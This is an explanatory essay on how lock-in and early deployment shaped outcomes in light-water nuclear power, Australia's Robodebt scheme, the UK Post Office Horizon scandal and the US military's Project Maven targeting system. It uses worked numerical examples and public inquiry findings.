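Public money also helped light water become the standard. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) estimates that the AEC did about 20 percent of all federal research and development just after the war and 10 percent by the early 1960s. Around 40 percent of that work was on power reactors. The government also took on part of the industry's liability for accidents. This support paid for a rapid expansion when light water was well ahead, though not all of it was for light water.

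### How a lead becomes permanent

Cowan was applying a theory from W. Brian Arthur, the economist who modelled lock-in. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) examined what happens when two new technologies compete and each improves as more people adopt it, an effect economists call increasing returns. Reactors improve with use mainly because builders learn from each plant how to improve the next. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, describes a different source of increasing returns in railways, where a track gauge is more useful to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur's paper began, it went through six years and 14 rewrites before a journal accepted it. The journal version came out in 1989.

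In the model, buyers arrive one at a time, each with an old machine to replace. They cannot wait, and they keep whatever they choose. Half of them, called R, naturally prefer technology A, and the other half, called S, prefer B. An outside observer does not know which kind will arrive next. If nA and nB are the numbers of earlier buyers who chose A and B, the payoffs are:

| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
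|---|---|---|
| R | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

The terms aR, bR, aS and bS are the values of each technology to each kind of buyer before anyone has adopted it. Each adoption of a technology then adds r to its value for an R buyer and s to its value for an S buyer.

At first every R buyer picks A and every S buyer picks B, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, as in a series of coin tosses. But R buyers switch to B once B's lead exceeds (aR − bR)/r, because experience with B then outweighs their preference for A. S buyers switch to A once A's lead exceeds (bS − aS)/s. Beyond either point, both kinds of buyer choose the leader, and each purchase puts it further ahead.

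Coin tosses will eventually bring the score to one of these two points, so one technology ends up with the market. Knowing all the payoffs is not enough to predict which one, because that depends on the order in which buyers arrive. If adoption instead made each technology worse, for example by raising the price of scarce materials, buyers would keep switching to whichever was behind, and the two would share the market.

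### An example with eight orders

Suppose, with invented figures, that utilities can buy either a light-water reactor or a gas-cooled one. Half of them care most about construction costs, and value light water at 10 points and gas at 7.5. The others care most about fuel costs, and value light water at 8 and gas at 12.5. Each earlier order for a design adds one point to its value. Gas is better for the industry as a whole, because its starting value averages 10 points across the two groups, against 9 for light water.

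Now suppose that six of the first seven buyers happen to care most about construction costs.

| Order | Buyer's main concern | Light water | Gas | Choice | Light water's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Construction | 10 | 7.5 | Light water | 1 |
| 2 | Construction | 11 | 7.5 | Light water | 2 |
| 3 | Fuel | 10 | 12.5 | Gas | 1 |
| 4 | Construction | 12 | 8.5 | Light water | 2 |
| 5 | Construction | 13 | 8.5 | Light water | 3 |
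| 6 | Construction | 14 | 8.5 | Light water | 4 |
| 7 | Construction | 15 | 8.5 | Light water | 5 |
| 8 | Fuel | 14 | 13.5 | Light water | 6 |

The eighth buyer would prefer a gas-cooled reactor if both designs were equally developed, but buys light water because it has been improved over six orders and gas over only one. Every later buyer does the same. A subsidy of just over half a point would have made the eighth buyer choose gas. Twenty orders later, a buyer with the same concerns would need a subsidy of more than 20 points.

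In this example, light water wins if it gets five orders ahead, and gas wins if it gets three ahead. From an even start, light water, the worse design, therefore wins three times in eight. If the Navy has already ordered three light-water reactors, and civilian builders benefit fully from that experience, light water's chance doubles to six in eight. With five naval orders, it is certain to win.

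In this model, early use teaches people only about the design they use, so nobody finds out how good the gas reactor would have become. Arthur suggested that a government could deal with this by paying for some adoption of promising but less popular designs.

The real market was less random than Arthur's model. He assumed that nobody could manipulate prices, whereas General Electric and Westinghouse sold plants at a loss to get ahead. He also found that two technologies can share a market if they stop improving after enough use. In his 1983 paper, he expected most ways of generating electricity to share a market because their costs eventually rise as they expand. But he seems to have been thinking of nuclear power competing with coal or hydroelectric dams, while Cowan compared one kind of reactor with another.

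### What small reactors could not show

Small reactors also proved a poor guide to the dangers of large ones. In the late 1960s utilities were ordering plants of 800 to 1,000 megawatts, although the industry had operated only units of about 200 megawatts or less. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation", and it had seemed to work for coal plants. Between the order for Oyster Creek in 1963 and its opening in 1969, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors. Utilities had therefore committed to a generation of large plants before they could learn from running one.

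Size matters because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay, at first releasing roughly 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's heat output at full power. For Shippingport that meant about 15 megawatts. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so it must remove about 200 megawatts just after shutdown. If a large pipe breaks and the emergency cooling fails, this heat can melt the core.

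Experts had been confident that if the core of a small reactor melted, the containment building would keep the radioactivity in. According to the NRC, they began to doubt that this would hold for larger reactors, partly because these produced more heat and partly because manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the concrete floor or cause a steam explosion. In October 1967, an AEC task force led by William Ergen, a reactor safety expert, concluded that a meltdown was improbable, but that containment could fail if the emergency cooling did. Utilities ordered more than 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967.

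Safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that engineers had hardly tested. The AEC had been planning a reactor in Idaho to test them since the early 1960s, but was still building it in 1969. When other tests raised doubts about the cooling systems, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them from Congress. Its regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970 while their caseload grew by about 600 percent, which left each of them with nearly five times as much work.

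### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

In 1977 Davis-Besse, a large new plant near Toledo, Ohio, provided the sort of early warning that the naval reactors could not. Its operators were still bringing it up to full power for the first time. Devanney's *A Little Background* describes its reactor as nearly identical to the one at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both.

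In these reactors, a tank called a pressuriser, with steam above and water below, keeps the main cooling water at about 150 atmospheres. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high. According to an NRC notice, the valve at Davis-Besse opened on the evening of 24 September 1977 and failed to close.

Cooling water escaped and the pressure fell, but the water level in the pressuriser rose. When pressure drops, steam bubbles can form elsewhere in the system and push water into the pressuriser, so it can fill while the reactor is losing water. The operators apparently took the high level to mean there was plenty of water, and they interfered with the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. The reactor had been at only 9 percent power, and the event had no serious consequences.

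A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that, had the incident happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, possibly damaging the fuel. An NRC official warned in January 1978 that operators were likely to make the same mistake again. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, analysed the misleading water level and sent his work to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's expert advisers. But the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC had passed the correct instructions on to utilities.

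### The same failure at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They saw the water level rising in the pressuriser and cut the flow from the emergency pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This time the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The reactor had been running at close to full power, so it had more than ten times as much heat to remove as Davis-Besse had in the earlier incident.

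About half of the core melted, according to the NRC. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have avoided damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. The containment building held, and only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's main cooling system. But the Commission put the cost, including clean-up and replacement electricity, at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the plant, and higher if they couldn't.

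An incident at Davis-Besse had exposed the danger on a nearly identical reactor 18 months before Three Mile Island, with almost no harm. Engineers had diagnosed the problem correctly, but utilities did not correct it. They could have greatly reduced the danger by telling operators to close the backup valve and to keep the pumps running when the pressure fell, whatever the water level. This did not require a new kind of reactor, so lock-in does not explain why they failed to act. Having many reactors of one design should have helped, because a lesson from one plant would apply directly to the others.

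The Commission partly explained this when it criticised the NRC for concentrating on large pipe breaks. A government study in 1974 had already found that small leaks were much more likely and could lead to the same consequences, but the NRC had not made systematic use of it. By the study's estimates, an accident like Three Mile Island was likely within the 400 or so reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) that American plants had run. Analysis and experience had therefore both pointed to the danger. The NRC began to put much more emphasis on operator training, small equipment failures and problems at other plants only after the accident.

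### Was light water the wrong choice?

Some writers blame lock-in for keeping safer reactors off the market. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a blog post that draws on Cowan's work, says that light water blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical". *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that reliance on light water kept engineers from developing a safer type even after severe accidents. These claims are harder to establish than the Navy's role in giving light water a head start, because nobody has built the rival designs in comparable numbers.

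The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have made a similar objection to stories of lock-in generally. Arthur had used the QWERTY keyboard as an example of an inefficient standard, citing a report that a rival layout, Dvorak, was 35 percent faster. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) showed that the evidence for Dvorak was weak. The best-known test, a wartime Navy study, had serious flaws, and August Dvorak, who had patented the layout, may have been involved in it. A more careful government test in 1956 found no benefit from retraining typists.

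In later work they argued that a standard can turn out to be inferior without anyone having made an avoidable mistake. People may not have been able to know about the better option, or switching may have cost more than it was worth. They reserved their strongest category of lock-in for cases where a better choice was known and feasible at the time, and they thought proven examples were very rare. Light water would be hard to fit into this category, because the Navy had tried sodium at sea and had good reason to prefer water. Proving that utilities made an avoidable mistake would require showing that, in about 1965, utilities could have known another design would be better by more than the cost of catching up.

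This is a good reply to the claim that the market failed, but it is less reassuring about safety. A choice can be sensible given what people know and still stop them from learning more about the alternatives.

Several of those alternatives did badly in practice. Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, suffered a partial meltdown in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked coolant flow. The helium-cooled Fort St. Vrain plant in Colorado had repeated trouble with water leaking into the system, and its owner closed it in 1989. Britain ordered a gas-cooled plant at Dungeness in 1965 that produced no electricity until 1983. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 used ordinary water for cooling but graphite to slow its neutrons, a combination that made it unstable at low power. Canada's heavy-water reactors, though, have worked well for decades.

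It is unfair to compare these failures with mature light-water plants, because the first few plants of any type tend to run badly. Arthur pointed out that when technologies improve with use, which one is superior depends partly on which one people have adopted. Still, the record makes it doubtful that a much safer reactor was ready.

### The Navy's own reactors

The Navy's record is the best evidence that early adoption can be safe. The Navy has operated reactors at sea since 1955 and has reported no reactor accident in more than 6,000 reactor-years. If naval reactors melted down at an average rate of one per 2,000 reactor-years, the chance of getting through 6,000 without a meltdown would be about 5 percent, so luck is unlikely to explain the record. However, naval reactors are smaller than civilian ones and have less heat to remove after shutdown.

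The record leaves out at least one loss that a reactor may have contributed to. USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 men aboard. Investigators thought a leak had led to an automatic reactor shutdown that left the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews could restore power faster.

Rickover's office had unusual power to make such changes. It controlled reactor design, crew training and the operating rules. Rickover personally interviewed the officers who would run the reactors, and he stayed in charge until 1982. If his engineers found a fault on one ship, he could order every other ship to correct it. No one had that authority over Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, where responsibility was split between the manufacturer, the regulator and two utilities.

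The Soviet navy adopted pressurised water reactors a few years after the Americans, and its safety record was far worse. In July 1961 the submarine K-19 lost coolant from a reactor that had no proper backup cooling system. Crewmen went into the reactor compartment to improvise one, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. In 1985 a reactor explosion during refuelling killed ten people on another submarine, K-431. Both navies started early with the same basic type of reactor, so the difference is probably due more to how carefully each navy built and supervised its reactors.

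American utilities adopted the Navy's type of reactor and hired many of the people it had trained, but they had no equivalent of Rickover's office. All four men on duty in the control room when the Three Mile Island accident began had served in the nuclear navy.

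## Robodebt and Horizon: government systems whose failures were known and denied

Unlike the reactor operators who needed the warning from Davis-Besse but never received it, Australia's Department of Human Services received repeated warnings about Robodebt, its scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, and carried on. The department tried the scheme on 2,600 people in 2015, with bad results. Over the next four years it demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how this had happened.

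### How averaging invents a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each fortnight's benefit on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers give the tax office only a total for the year, or for a stated period of employment. For years the department had compared the two sets of figures, and its staff had looked into about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year.

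Under Robodebt, the department wrote to people about a mismatch and asked them to explain it online. If they did not, a computer divided the total pay the employer had reported evenly across the fortnights, recalculated the benefit and raised a debt for the difference. The Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes this method as "essentially unfair".

In an example with invented rates, the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A woman has no work from July to December and claims the benefit for 13 fortnights. In January she starts a job at $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of the tax year in June, she has earned $26,000, has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

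| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $0 | $2,000 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $600 | $0 |
| Benefit due according to averaging | $175 | $0 |

By averaging, the department would calculate that she had been overpaid $425 in each of the first 13 fortnights, or $5,525 in all. It often added a 10 percent "recovery fee", which would bring her bill to $6,077.50.

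If her employer had given the exact dates of the job, the computer would have divided $26,000 by 13 and found no debt. But employers were allowed to give the whole tax year instead. She could also end up with the debt by answering honestly. Many people logged on and confirmed that the annual total was right, and the system then averaged it without warning them.

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for the Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that students are especially unlikely to have such steady earnings, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

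### What officials knew before the launch

Officials had good evidence of the fault before they sent any letters. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The same year, Human Services used only old case files to compare averaged debts with debts its staff had worked out by hand. The two amounts differed in just over 95 percent of cases, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

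In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services, received a briefing that said the plan would need new legislation. He signed the briefing on 20 February and told the departments to develop the idea. By 3 March they had a draft Cabinet proposal that said no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal later that month. The government expected the package that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

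The Robodebt pilot ran in May and June 2015, first with 1,000 people and then with 1,600. Staff did by hand what the online system would later do. About 60 percent of the people did not respond, far above the rate assumed in the budget. The Commission called this "alarming" because it meant about 60 percent of reviews at full scale would probably end in an inaccurate debt (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*).

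Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services. According to a November email, Mark Withnell, a senior manager, had said the brief would not go to her. The Commission could not tell whether she had learned the results some other way. The department had already started a manual version of the scheme on 1 July, the start date in the Cabinet proposal and the day after the pilot's last month ended.

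CEDA, an Australian think tank, has argued that a pilot would probably have shown that income averaging was not enough evidence of a debt. A pilot in 2015 did show this, but few people saw the results.

### Twenty thousand letters a week

The online system went live in July 2016 in a limited release, the last stage of which covered about 1,000 people. In September the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, contacting as many people in a week as its staff had once reviewed in a year. The whole 2015 pilot had covered fewer people than the department now contacted in a day. Nobody had properly evaluated the pilot or the manual version, and the department had put off testing the screens with users until 2017.

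Robodebt sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted one job twice because it failed to match the employer's name. Its letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance section's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. Many letters went to old addresses.

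By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, had issued a press release two months earlier celebrating A$4.5 million a day in new welfare debts.

By then the failures were public. Newspapers had run many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about them from debt collectors, and one about a young man's suicide. The country's main welfare charity body had written to Tudge to explain what was wrong with averaging. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had been raising the problem with her managers since early 2016, wrote directly to Campbell. The Commission thought the government should then have dropped or drastically changed the scheme. Instead the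 department added a manual check and paused averaging for people who had not finished their reviews, then resumed it in August.

### How the scheme survived its critics

Several people challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that income averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal. It followed the tribunal's order for the person who had won, but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not find out that they had a winning argument.

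The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, began looking into the scheme in January 2017. Social Services sent him a new opinion from one of its own lawyers that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, but withheld the 2014 advice. When his staff pressed for the older advice, officials handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the plan to deal with the problem. The Ombudsman's report in April criticised the online system but said its rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited the report against their critics for the next two years, so the review probably protected the scheme.

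Other warnings never got beyond the two departments. PricewaterhouseCoopers had nearly finished a critical report for Human Services in 2017, and the Commission concluded that Campbell decided the firm should not deliver it. In August 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging, and the department paid the bill but never asked for a final version.

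Two women challenged the scheme in the Federal Court in 2019. After Madeleine Masterton filed the first case, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Deanna Amato filed the second in June. On 24 September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told Human Services that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Eight weeks later, the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. The court then declared, as part of a settlement with Amato, that averaged income was not sufficient proof, much as the department's lawyers had said five years earlier.

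In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel another A$1.751 billion in debts. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives the number of victims as more than 500,000, which probably includes people who had not yet paid anything. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

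Victims received about A$112 million in compensation from a class action in 2022. They appealed after the Commission uncovered new evidence, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Refunds and compensation total about A$1.33 billion. Reuters (2025) reports A$2.4 billion, which seems to include some of the cancelled debts.

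### What officials said in their defence

Officials often said that averaging was a long-standing practice and only a last resort, which was partly true. Staff had used it before Robodebt, but seldom, and usually when the person agreed that it matched what they had earned. Under Robodebt it was hardly a last resort, since it produced the debts of 76 percent of the people in the online system, and of between 52 and 66 percent in later years.

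Human Services also argued that it was entitled to act on the best evidence available. The Commission replied that even the best available evidence has to be good enough to support the decision. If the only evidence is a person's annual income, the best estimate of their earnings in a fortnight may be one twenty-sixth of it, but that estimate cannot show that the person was overpaid.

The department said that about 80 percent of the letters it sent in late 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20 percent its error rate. The department reasonably objected that a letter was only a request for information. But many of the debts in the 80 percent came from income averaging, so the real error rate was probably far higher than the critics claimed.

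Campbell said she had failed to correct the misleading Cabinet proposal through an oversight, but the Commission did not believe her. Stuart Robert, the last minister in charge of the scheme, said Cabinet solidarity obliged him to defend it in public. The Commission accepted that he had to support the policy, but said that nothing obliged him to quote figures he knew could not be right.

Morrison said he had relied on his departments. The Royal Commission said he had "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility", in a chapter sealed until 2026 and quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2026). The National Anti-Corruption Commission then cleared him, Campbell and two other officials of corrupt conduct. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 and that Serena Wilson, a senior official there, had intentionally misled the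 Ombudsman in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because some of the main evidence would have been inadmissible in a criminal court.

### Why the pilot protected nobody

Nobody had decided beforehand what trial result would stop Robodebt. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a regulator sees the results of a trial and can then make the company withdraw its product. But Human Services ran its own trial, kept the results to itself, and had already promised Cabinet the savings.

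The department also measured success by the number of reviews it completed and the money it saved, so a false debt counted in the scheme's favour. Suppose 60 people in 100 ignore a letter and the computer gives each of them a false debt of $2,000. The department records 60 completed reviews and $120,000 in savings. If its staff checked with the employers instead, they would take much longer and find no savings. By this measure, the pilot's 60 percent non-response rate could look like a success.

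The scheme also put the burden of proof on the recipient. Someone who had moved house, or whose old employer had gone out of business, could not disprove the debt, and the department treated the lack of an answer as confirmation. It also could not distinguish people who paid because they were frightened or confused from people who owed the money. The department therefore learned very little about its mistakes, however many it made.

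Most of the people affected had little power to make the government respond to their complaints. The average refund was a little under A$2,000, which is a lot of money to someone on benefits but too little to justify going to court. When some people complained publicly, the government gave journalists information about their cases. The Commission called Tudge's use of such information an abuse of power.

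Officials also had reasons to avoid finding out whether averaging was lawful. In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on it, and the Commission found that Campbell had the work stopped. Once officials had a clear opinion that averaging was unlawful, they would have to end the scheme and pay people back. The computer would have been easy to switch off at any time, but each week of letters made repayment more expensive and the mistake harder to admit.

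The department expanded the scheme much faster than anyone could review it. The tribunal reviewed debts one at a time, on appeal, while the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By the time the tribunal ruled in March 2017, the department had already raised about 100,000 averaged debts. If the department had stayed at 1,000 letters a week until the first cases were decided, the same ruling would have come when far fewer people had been harmed.

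### Horizon

The British Post Office denied the faults in its Horizon accounting system for much longer. It began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, mostly self-employed shopkeepers, run most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for any money missing from their accounts. During a live trial that year, the Post Office and its supplier, part of the Fujitsu group, argued over errors in the branch accounts. They agreed on some extra checks and went ahead with the national rollout.

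When Horizon showed a shortfall, the subpostmaster had to pay it or prove that the computer was wrong. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence. About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

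Horizon's faults were harder to spot than Robodebt's because they were intermittent. If a bug affects one branch in a hundred, the other 99 subpostmasters have no problem to report, and the affected one looks like a thief. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could compare complaints from different branches. Many subpostmasters later recalled ringing the helpline and being told that nobody else had the problem.

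In December 2019, after about 550 subpostmasters had sued the Post Office, a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. He also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

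The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, apologised in a 2025 statement and said the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters". Its later message, *We apologise unreservedly*, said victims had received more than £1.2 billion, paid to 9,100 people. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) says the first volume covers redress and human suffering, and lists what senior executives knew, and when, as a separate subject. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* said the rest of the report would be published in September 2026 at the earliest, and that the police were waiting for it before recommending charges.

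### Who benefits from the reforms

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations about Robodebt, and several address the ways officials had hidden the problem. It recommended that departments attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals and have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended that the tribunal publish important welfare decisions and that independent experts be able to examine the rules that automated systems follow. According to Services Australia, the government has accepted 56 of the recommendations, some only in principle. By 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission was satisfied that the changes to the budget process and to departments' dealings with the Ombudsman were in place.

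This kind of learning may well protect people from the next bad scheme, but advocates of early deployment expect to learn while the harm is still small. The two departments knew in 2014 that averaging was inaccurate and probably unlawful. Over the next five years, Australia mainly learned how easily officials could get around the people who were supposed to check on them.

None of the Commission's 57 recommendations would require a department to publish the results of a pilot, or to meet a set standard before expanding a scheme. The Commission asked the government only to "consider" setting up a body to monitor automated decisions.

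The victims have gained much less from what the government learned. They got their money back, and some are now getting compensation. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, says those who asked for an individual assessment of their claim will wait until at least mid-2028, almost 12 years after the department began sending 20,000 letters a week.

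## Project Maven: military AI from drone video to the Iran war

Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme, took on more dangerous jobs as it grew, whereas Robodebt did the same job first for a thousand people and then for hundreds of thousands. In 2017 Maven marked people and vehicles in video from small drones. In 2026 it helped American commanders pick targets in a war against Iran. On the first day of that war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Maven's role in the strike is still disputed. The military had started small and fixed many of the faults it found, as advocates of early deployment recommend, but each success encouraged commanders to use the system for higher-stakes work.

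### Dots on a screen

The idea for Project Maven came from Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon who wanted software to watch drone footage. A colleague paid a San Francisco start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified video, and the model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. That was enough to persuade Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted it in the field by the end of the year. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026) takes this account from *Project Maven* (2026), a history by the journalist Katrina Manson.

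The team met the deadline in December by deploying an algorithm that picked out objects in video from the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan led the project, and his team planned to keep refining the algorithm as testing continued over the next few months. After a week, the algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

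In Manson's account of the early days, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them make some use of it, and during one live raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

The two accounts may describe different places, since Trajectory puts the first deployment in the Middle East. But both figures could also be true of a single algorithm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video shows 1,000 objects, of which 100 are people and the rest are bushes, rocks and goats. An algorithm that classifies 80 percent of each group correctly will flag 80 of the people and 180 of the other objects. Although it is 80 percent accurate overall, 180 of its 260 alerts, or 69 percent, are wrong.

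Wrong alerts usually did little harm at this stage. Analysts were watching the same video and could see when an alert was wrong, so a false alarm wasted only a few seconds. When the software didn't help, they unplugged it. By the end of 2018 Maven had spread to more than 60 sites, including at least eight in Afghanistan, though many of its intended users were still reluctant to use it.

### Scarlet Dragon

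Maven's detections first appeared in whatever program a unit already used to watch video. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built a platform for them, which became the Maven Smart System. It combines images from satellites and other sensors, highlights possible targets, and sends strike requests up the chain of command. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting and developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

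*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how these exercises worked. Each began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, and company engineers sat beside the soldiers, teaching them the system and noting what frustrated them. When a change in the weather made one algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. They also learned to switch an algorithm off when its accuracy dropped, whereas the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust their system.

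The study found that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. But the 2003 cell was directing attacks in a real war, while the corps showed what it could do mainly in exercises. Probasco's team relied on interviews with people who had built or used the system, and on one exercise that they watched. The comparison is also about efficiency and doesn't measure how often either group chose the wrong target.

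In 2024 Maven was still less accurate than human analysts. Bloomberg reported that it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad conditions. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeated these figures after Minab, but they are too old to show how accurate the current software is. Even at the accuracy reported in 2024, Maven could still be useful. If an analyst can study 100 objects in a shift and the software can scan 10,000, the analyst identifies 84 correctly and the software 6,000. It makes sense to use the software first, provided that someone has time to check its 4,000 mistakes.

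Army leaders wanted units to work much faster, making 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions not to fire. For a cell of 20 people, that would allow an average of 72 seconds of one person's time per decision.

General Erik Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps and later led US Central Command (CENTCOM), judged its progress by how efficiently it found and struck targets. This measure was better than counting software milestones, and it left the developers free to change direction. But it also made faults that slowed soldiers down more likely to get attention than faults that quickly led them to a wrong target.

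### From Ukraine to Iran

The corps deployed to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By May it was frequently using Maven to send "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, who did the firing. The points often included a possible target's approximate location, its elevation and a time stamp. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

After that, Maven spread through all the armed services. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that it was credited with providing targeting information for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024. NATO bought its own version the following year. Human approval also became faster and perhaps less thorough. One officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to TechYes (2026), an official told Manson that the technology had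 raised the number of US targets from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models could raise it to 5,000.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, a month after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), reports that they used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The 24-hour total averages about one target every 86 seconds. The first day was nearly twice the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" campaign in Iraq, according to an NPR transcript in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified the highest-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them.

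### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. On the morning of 28 February, staff announced that the school was closing because war had begun, and phoned parents to collect their children. At least two missiles hit the school within about half an hour. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. In April the local prosecutor put the final toll at 156, down from the 168 officials had given earlier. Some press reports still use the higher numbers.

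The missiles were almost certainly American. Experts judged fragments from the site to be consistent with the Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, and video showed a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door that day. Just Security notes that no other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. According to Airwars, the US government had not officially admitted causing the deaths as of June.

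Most public information about why the strike happened comes from unnamed officials, who agree that the main cause was an outdated target record. The American database still listed the school building as a naval facility. The building had once been part of the naval compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, and images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the compound and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

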